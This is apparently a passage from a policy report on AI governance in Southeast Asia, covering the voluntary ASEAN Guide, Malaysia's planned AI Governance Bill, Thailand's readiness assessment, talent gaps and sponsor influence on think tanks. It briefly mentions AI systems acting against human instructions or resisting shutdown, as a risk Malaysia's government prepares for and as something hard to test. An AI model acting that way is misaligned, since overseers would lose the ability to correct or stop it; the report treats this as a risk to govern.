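| Internal governance | Puts a senior manager in charge and trains loan officers | The model's purpose, expected costs and benefits, and who is responsible |
| Human involvement | Rates severity as high and leaves decisions to officers | Likely harm to each group, and the reasons for the level of control |
| Operations | Compares error rates, and checks whether an item such as postcode stands in for ethnicity | Sources of data and changes to it, test results, and performance after launch |
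| Communication | Tells applicants about the model and explains refusals | Explanations, complaints and the results of reviews |

The Guide suggests explaining a decision by telling applicants what would have changed it, for example that they would have got the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower. This is more useful to a rejected applicant than a score.

If the bank ignores all this, the Guide itself imposes no penalty. No ASEAN body inspects the model or fines the bank, and the Guide gives the 900 self-employed people no right to a review. They may never learn that a model was involved. The bank could get bad publicity, but only if someone notices the pattern, which is less likely if the bank has kept no records.

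The Guide expressly leaves national law unchanged. In Indonesia, for instance, the 2022 data protection law contains safeguards relevant to automated decisions, and the financial regulator has issued AI guidelines for banks. Fitriani and Pieter Pandie describe both in a chapter of Karthik Nachiappan's collection *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (2026), and say that enforcement of the data law is uneven. Fitriani is an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and a consultant for CSIS Indonesia, where Pandie works.

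### What ASEAN has added since

The promised guidance on generative AI came out on 17 January 2025 at that year's meeting of digital ministers, which Juwita (2025) covered in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*. It is also voluntary, but it is aimed more directly at governments than the 2024 text. ASEAN (2025) includes research on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) among the supplement's policy areas, but lists "frontier and systemic risks" for future consideration.

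The ministers also approved a Responsible AI Roadmap that January, as Kao (2025), ASEAN's secretary-general, said in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*. The roadmap sets out steps for 2025 to 2030, including assessments of each country's readiness. The working group that the Guide proposed now exists. Its partners include the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft and Google, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from Singapore's media and technology regulator.

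The ASEAN AI Safety Network is harder to assess because some of it may still be only a plan. ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration to establish it in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes the network as voluntary. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network is meant to support the working group and senior digital officials by pooling expertise, guiding policy and spreading good practice, but the listed tasks do not include testing models or inspecting companies.

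Malaysia is to host a permanent secretariat, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*. The Sun's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network* reported that its office was due to start work in early 2026. In January the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, confirmed the location in The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). It is unclear whether the office has opened.

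Indonesia called for a common framework in June 2026. A call from one member does not bind the others.

### The arguments over voluntary guidance

Jose Miguelito Enriquez, who studied in Manila and now researches ASEAN's digital rules at a Singapore institute, gives three reasons in Nachiappan's collection for ASEAN's preference for voluntary rules. First, officials can revise guidance quickly as the technology changes. Second, the members' digital economies differ greatly in size. ASEAN's digital economy reached about US$305 billion in 2025, but the six largest economies accounted for nearly 98% of it, leaving a little over US$6 billion for the other five members. Third, a binding rule achieves little in a country that cannot enforce it.

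In *Navigating Thailand's AI Law*, first published in March 2025, Khemmapat Trisadikoon and Wichayada Umponkitviwat of TDRI warn that very strict rules could make Thailand more dependent on foreign AI, because foreign products would be the ones able to meet them. They see promise in "sandboxes", where companies try out AI under flexible rules while existing law on matters such as privacy still applies. But they want safeguards to keep up with new risks, including bias and the misuse of personal data.

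Farlina Said's chapter in Nachiappan's collection describes a middle course. Malaysian statutes often define what counts as misuse and give agencies the power to investigate, while guidelines, which are easier to change, set out the detailed practice. She also thinks trade shapes the country's choices on AI. Malaysia wants to be a digital hub for the region, so it gains from rules that match its neighbours', and this helps explain why it championed the safety network. (The collection gives her title as senior analyst, not director.)

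Enriquez himself makes the main argument against relying on guidance, which is that national ambitions can easily override regional goals when nobody enforces the rules. He therefore wants evaluations of whether governments adopt ASEAN's recommendations, and suggests that the working group could help keep national policies in line with regional ones. Without such evaluations, it is hard to tell whether the guide has changed what companies do.

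One of Farlina's examples is NurAI, an assistant that Malaysia helped to develop. It is built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and researchers found that it repeated Beijing's official narratives unless someone corrected it. The Guide recommends learning as much as possible about an open-source model before building on it, but a developer in a hurry can skip that advice.

Indonesia, which supports the ASEAN Guide, may show what can happen when a government has little else to rely on. Fitriani and Pandie found no lead authority for AI. The communications ministry, the national cyber agency and the police have overlapping roles, and a 2025 law also gave the armed forces a part in countering cyber threats. In January 2026 the government blocked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, because people were using it to make sexual deepfakes without the victims' consent. It restored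 access after X committed to safeguards.

This shows that a government can act against an AI company without an AI law. But Indonesia acted after the harm was done, and no specific rule had set out beforehand what would get a company blocked. Indonesia also has a market that a global company would not want to lose, so Laos, with its much smaller market, would probably have less success with the same threat.

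The best argument for voluntary guidance is that a regulator without skilled staff cannot enforce a complicated law. But companies also need skilled staff to follow guidance, and a small lender in a poorer member state may find it just as hard to test a model for bias. Weak capacity is therefore a good reason to keep binding duties few and simple, rather than to rule them out. For the loan model, a duty to tell applicants about the model and let them ask for a human review would be fairly easy to check, and it would help the people whom the Guide leaves without a remedy.

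### Where national laws stand in December 2026

Vietnam has gone furthest beyond voluntary rules. Its National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, effective March 2026. It is unclear whether Vietnamese think tanks helped draft it.

Malaysia is still preparing its AI Governance Bill, although ISIS Malaysia advised in 2024 against hasty legislation. Farlina's chapter, published in June 2026, expected a dedicated law that year. The government held a consultation in July, when The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026) reported that the bill would cover developers and deployers, and AI systems throughout their lifecycle. In September Gobind expected to present it to parliament that quarter, or in the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By October the expected date was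 early 2027.

The bill is risk-based, so duties grow with the harm a system could do. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight. If the final text treats credit scoring as high-risk, the bank in the example would have to do much of what the ASEAN Guide only recommends.

The government is also considering more distant risks. In late October, Gobind said it was right to prepare for AI systems that might act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. ISIS Malaysia's chairman raised this loss-of-control problem in 2024.

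On 24 November Gobind told parliament that the bill would create a system for reporting AI incidents, so that officials could spot patterns and improve safeguards. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) adds that the government is developing crisis protocols, and that the risks it is considering include children's emotional dependence on chatbots. The government is also setting up a Malaysia AI Safety Institute to research and test for risks.

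ISIS Malaysia's 2024 white paper had recommended both a safety institute and a record of harms. The bill's resemblance to the paper is encouraging for ISIS Malaysia, but other countries had AI safety institutes by then, so officials could have taken the idea from elsewhere. Farlina writes that the National AI Office convened working groups on AI security, governance and legislation, and mentions no role for ISIS Malaysia in drafting the bill.

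Fitriani and Pandie found no dedicated AI law in Indonesia as of June 2026. The communications ministry had published the AI roadmap that officials were drafting when CSIS Indonesia held its symposium in August 2025. The government has chosen to make binding rules through presidential regulations, which the president can issue without a vote in parliament. It is unclear whether the regulations were in force by December, or whether CSIS researchers contributed to them beyond discussions like the symposium.

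Thailand has written several drafts of its AI rules. In April 2022 the government introduced a draft decree that would have required operators of high-risk AI to register and meet safety standards, banned some uses and set penalties. Within months, official policy had shifted towards promoting the industry. A second draft proposed a committee to support AI businesses, sandboxes and data-sharing, along with requirements on transparency and bias. It also proposed a compensation fund for cases where nobody can identify who is responsible for the damage. The fund would not help the rejected loan applicants, because the bank is clearly responsible in their case.

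Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat prefer a "third approach". Voluntary ethical principles, like the ASEAN Guide's, would guide most uses of AI, and a law would restrict high-risk applications that could endanger people's lives and safety. A loan model could harm people's livelihoods without endangering their lives, so it might be subject only to the voluntary principles unless banking rules covered it.

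Thailand's latest draft Act dates from July 2026, more than a year after their article, and it is unclear how far the draft had advanced by December. TDRI lists drafting AI laws among its projects, but the article does not say that the institute worked on any of the government's drafts.

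## What skills, money and institutions are missing?

AI readiness is the extent to which a country has the laws, skills, data, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI. Thailand assessed its own readiness in 2024 and 2025, and TDRI's digital law team did part of the work. According to the results, the country has excellent internet access and a lot of official activity, but few AI researchers and no system for checking whether an AI product is safe.

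### Thailand's readiness assessment

Thailand assessed its readiness for AI using a method from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The method is meant to help governments carry out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries adopted. It combines statistics, a review of laws and the views of people who work in the field, and sorts the findings into five dimensions. The executive summary of UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) gives no overall score, so the result is closer to a diagnosis than a ranking.

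The National Science and Technology Development Agency, a state body, led the work with its electronics centre. TDRI helped with consultations, policy analysis and the recommendations, and the European Union provided funding. More than 30 institutions from government, universities, business and civil society took part in surveys and interviews. Then 114 people attended a feedback meeting in February 2025, 89 attended another in March, and over 100 attended a workshop in May to check the findings.

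An agency under the science ministry led the assessment, which is a weakness because the ministry had helped write the national AI strategy. The report still criticises the annual progress reports for listing achievements without analysing what went wrong, and finds that business has too few seats on the national AI committee.

| Dimension | In Thailand's favour | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Laws on data protection and cybersecurity | No AI law; no explicit right to refuse automated decisions |
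| Social and cultural | Men and women use the internet almost equally | Women are 16.7% of software developers; most government AI tools use Central Thai |
| Scientific and educational | 29% of graduates in 2022 studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics | Research spending is 1.21% of GDP; 18 AI publications per million people in 2023 |
| Economic | 74% of organisations are preparing to use AI | Only 18% use it; an estimated shortage of 80,000 AI professionals |
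| Technical and infrastructural | 89.5% of people are online; one supercomputer ranked in the world's top 70 in 2022 | 0.59 data centres per million people; no framework for testing or certifying AI |

The science ministry's estimate of a shortage of 80,000 professionals is uncertain. The report that gives the estimate also describes demand for AI skills as limited, and TDRI counted 22,800 AI-related job advertisements in the year to March 2025. Both numbers could be right if the ministry was estimating future need rather than current vacancies. If so, training 80,000 people quickly would leave many of them without AI work. The shortage of researchers is clearer, since only 52 people in Thailand had AI research listed in two large academic databases.

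The government's own lack of skills matters more for regulation. Technical staff make up 0.5% of civil servants. The academy that teaches officials digital skills offers courses only to IT staff and doesn't cover AI ethics or governance. An official who buys an AI system for a welfare office may therefore have had no training in what to ask the supplier.

Thailand's procurement rules require a special committee to approve government computer projects worth more than 100 million baht. The committee considers only technical feasibility and financial efficiency, and nobody has to assess how the system could affect people's rights.

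Thailand's data protection law gives people the right to see, correct and erase their data, but it doesn't explicitly give a borrower wrongly rejected by a bank's model the right to have a person decide instead. Few people know the law well enough to use the rights it gives them. In one survey, 87.8% of people had heard of the law, but only 3.72% understood it well. Awareness may be improving, since complaints to the data regulator rose from 204 to 616 in a year.

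Thailand's digital ministry has issued voluntary guidelines on AI ethics, but UNESCO also found in its assessment that few small and medium-sized online platforms had adopted them, because adoption was neither required nor rewarded.

### What the assessment recommends

The report makes 22 recommendations on law, institutions, skills, inclusion, investment and research. Fourteen are high priority, all with a timeline of 2025–2026. They include:

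- a national framework for assessing the risks of AI, starting with areas such as healthcare, policing and finance;
- facilities that test AI systems in realistic conditions before anyone relies on them;
- AI ethics in schools and universities, with training for teachers;
- an AI course for all government employees, not only IT staff;
- more data centres outside Bangkok, and rules that let clean energy producers sell electricity to them directly.

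Two of the four low-priority recommendations are a right to object to automated decisions and guidelines for government purchases of AI, both with timelines running to 2030. Their low ranking is hard to defend, because officials will keep buying AI systems in the meantime and a purchasing guideline costs far less than a data centre. The time needed to amend a law could explain a late deadline but not a low priority.

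The research target looks unattainable. The report's target is for Thailand to raise research spending to 2.5% of GDP by 2030, with 0.5–0.7% of GDP for AI alone. Based on 2021 figures, 0.5% of GDP is about 80 billion baht a year. The government set aside 1.29 billion baht for AI research from 2023 to June 2024. Companies would have to supply most of the difference, but Thai programming and computer consultancy firms together spent only 47.5 million baht on training, research, planning and development in 2022.

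It is unclear how many of the fourteen urgent recommendations Thailand has carried out, and the timeline for them is about to end. UNESCO suggests repeating the assessment after the national strategy finishes in 2027, which would show how many were completed.

### Enforcement, talent and coordination

AI Singapore, a research programme, held roundtables on AI governance in Bangkok and Jakarta. The roundtable reports collect opinions from officials, academics and companies, so they are better evidence of what people in the field worry about than of how large each problem is.

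The main worry in Bangkok was that Thailand would copy European rules it could not enforce, Orlowski reports in *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #1*. One participant felt that Thailand was behaving like a rich country before becoming one. Orlowski points out that strict rules can become weak regulation in practice, or something worse if officials enforce them unevenly. Participants also doubted that decision-makers had the will to enforce new laws. That problem is separate from a lack of staff, and training cannot solve it. Basic infrastructure was also missing in much of the health system, where patient records were not yet digital and AI systems could not use them.

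The Jakarta meeting on 16 May 2025 dealt with talent and research. In *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #3*, Koh cites an estimate that Indonesia will need about 9 million digital professionals by 2030 and will be 2.5 million short. The estimate covers digital workers in general and gives little indication of how many AI specialists are missing.

Koh more usefully divides the talent gap into three groups: everyday users, developers, and "AI guardians", the regulators and policymakers who oversee the technology. Many guardians are still learning to use AI in their own work. Yet most of the training Koh describes, such as coding in primary schools and certificates in data science, is for users and developers. One exception is a state statistics college that teaches AI to civil servants. Indonesia could therefore train millions of digital workers and still have too few people who can question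 an AI company about its product.

Money and coordination are also problems. Indonesian AI research is scattered across institutions, and promising pilot projects rarely grow. Public grants may require a finished product, which discourages experiments that could fail. The government offers tax relief for research in 18 priority sectors, but some companies are reluctant to claim it for fear of an audit, which participants called a "Batman trap".

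### Can Indonesia pay with data?

At CSIS Indonesia's April 2026 forum, vice minister Stella Christie proposed using the country's data to get around these shortages. "If we control the data, we can buy algorithms and computing power," Christie said. AI depends on all three, Christie said, and Indonesia would find it extremely difficult to catch up with the United States or China on algorithms. The computing power to train one large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But Christie said Indonesia has a lot of data because it has the world's fourth-largest population. Yuniar A. reported the speech, which gave Christie's view and not the institute's.

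Some evidence supports this. Adapting an existing model costs much less than building one, and local data can make the result better than what foreign companies offer. Koh describes an Indonesian start-up that combined a multinational's technology with its own data to build an open model for the Indonesian language. The model outperforms many global models because it fits the language and culture better.

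However, someone has to collect, clean and label data before a large population yields a large dataset. Thailand's experience suggests this takes a lot of work. Its official statistics score well internationally, but its ministries hold many datasets that are out of date or unlabelled. Foreign platforms already hold data on much of what Indonesians do online, and Indonesia's data protection law limits what anyone can do with personal records. Data is also easy to copy. A company that has bought a dataset has little reason to pay for it again, so Indonesia would need new data to keep its bargaining power.

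Some things are hard to get in exchange for data. Malaysia's NurAI shows that local developers can inherit problems, such as political bias, from the model they start with. Indonesia would also need experts to judge what its data is worth and whether the model it gets in return is good. Christie seems to accept this and has said that the country's largest investments should go to talent. This is the stronger part of the argument, because skilled people would be useful even if the data were worth less than Christie hopes.

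### Students are ahead of their schools

In February 2026, the ASEAN Foundation, the bloc's development arm, published findings from a survey of students, educators and parents on AI in education. The survey was part of a programme that the foundation started in 2024 with US$5 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, according to Aqil (2026) in *ASEAN report finds region eager for AI but lacking guidance*. Researchers at King Mongkut's University of Technology Thonburi in Bangkok carried out the study, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *How Prepared Are ASEAN’s Education Systems for an AI-Driven Future?* (2026).

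The shares who reported using generative AI were:

| Country | Students | Educators |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 95.25% | 46.2% |
| Philippines | 83.4% | 73.07% |
| Thailand | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| Vietnam | 89.3% | 81.9% |

The Indonesian figures are from Aqil, who also reports that 62.19% of parents had used such tools. The Philippine figures are from GMA News. The others are from two 2026 articles in The Star, *Thailand leads Asean in AI usage but faces challenges in readiness* and *AI usage widespread in Ho Chi Minh City, but literacy gaps persist*. The Thai student figure is for regular use of AI tools, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

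The sample may have been small. The ASEAN Secretariat's *ASEAN Digital Outlook* (2026) describes a survey by the same university of 710 educators and 1,785 students aged 18 and over in ten countries. This is probably the same study, although the count includes no parents. If so, it covered an average of about 70 educators per country, and the Indonesian figure for educators could be off by around 12 percentage points in either direction, even with a random sample. That margin is far too small to explain the 49-point gap between students and educators. It is unclear how the researchers chose the respondents, which could matter more than the sample size because people who already use AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

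Schools and universities are less prepared for AI than their educators and students. Across the region, 44% of educators told the university's researchers that they had adequate resources for AI, and 41% said their institution had enough technical expertise. Among students, 80% used AI for assignments, although 57% considered it plagiarism. In Vietnam, nearly two-thirds of educators had taken an AI course, but only about a quarter of students had formal training, and tests showed gaps in basic understanding despite high confidence.

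These figures describe AI use in education, not a government's ability to regulate AI. At the CSIS forum, Christie complained that people often mistake knowing how to use AI applications for AI literacy, when the harder skill is judging whether the output is right. A country could score well on use and still have very few people who can check a model for bias.

The Philippine and Vietnamese results also come from a Thai university. It is unclear what the Philippine Institute for Development Studies or Vietnam's own institutes have found about AI readiness, jobs and skills in their countries.

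### Who pays for the institutes' research?

Google.org also helped to fund both AI Singapore roundtables, and Google is CSIS Indonesia's partner in SAIL. The ASEAN Secretariat lists four people from Google among the contributors to its *Digital Outlook*. Much of the evidence on what the region lacks therefore depends on Google, which would gain if governments and schools concluded that they needed more AI training and infrastructure. The findings include cheating and overreliance, so they are not simply good publicity for AI, but a second survey with different funding would be valuable.

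Microsoft and Malaysia's communications regulator also sponsor ISIS Malaysia, South Korea's mission to ASEAN sponsors CSIS Indonesia, and ministries and agencies hire TDRI. Some of these sponsors pose a greater risk to the institutes' independence than others. South Korea has little to lose from Farlina Said's proposal to classify scams differently, whereas Microsoft and Google have a lot at stake in how governments regulate AI and online platforms. A think tank can also find it hard to criticise a ministry it hopes to work for again.

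The institutes address possible sponsor influence mainly through disclosure. ISIS Malaysia and CSIS Indonesia disclose the roles of Microsoft, Google and South Korea, so readers can take them into account. SAIL has also published results that its sponsor Google, which owns YouTube, may not have welcomed, such as the criticism of platforms in its Indonesian survey.

Disclosure is less useful for spotting research that nobody did. SAIL mostly studies how scammers, political operatives and foreign states misuse technology. A study of Google's market power, or of how Google trains its models, would be a harder test of the lab's independence. It is unclear how much money any of these sponsors gave, or whether the institutes limit what a sponsor may change in a draft. Publishing the amounts and any such limits would answer critics better than a general disclaimer that the views are the authors'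 own.

### Small teams and no model testing

The research teams are small. CERT's three researchers all hold other posts, and a lack of staff limited SAIL's work on foreign manipulation. It is unclear how many people work on AI law at TDRI. Most senior researchers trained in law, politics, economics or international relations. This training suits the study of institutions but is less helpful for judging a company's technical claims. TDRI has programmers, but they work in a separate team.

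None of the three institutes is known to test AI models. Their researchers interview people, run surveys and workshops, review laws and collect cases. When they write about how an AI system behaves, they generally have to rely on its developer, the press or researchers elsewhere.

These think tanks could run some useful tests themselves. A small team could put the same few hundred questions about elections and suspected scams to popular chatbots in Malay, Javanese, Thai and English, then compare the answers. The team would need some programming skills and good speakers of each language, but no data centre. SAIL already knows which false stories circulated before Indonesia's 2024 election, and TDRI's programmers could automate the questions.

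Testing whether an advanced model would help a hacker or resist being shut down is much harder, because it takes specialists and often the developer's cooperation. The AI safety institute that Malaysia is setting up is more likely to do this work than a think tank, provided it can hire specialists, who are in demand across the region.
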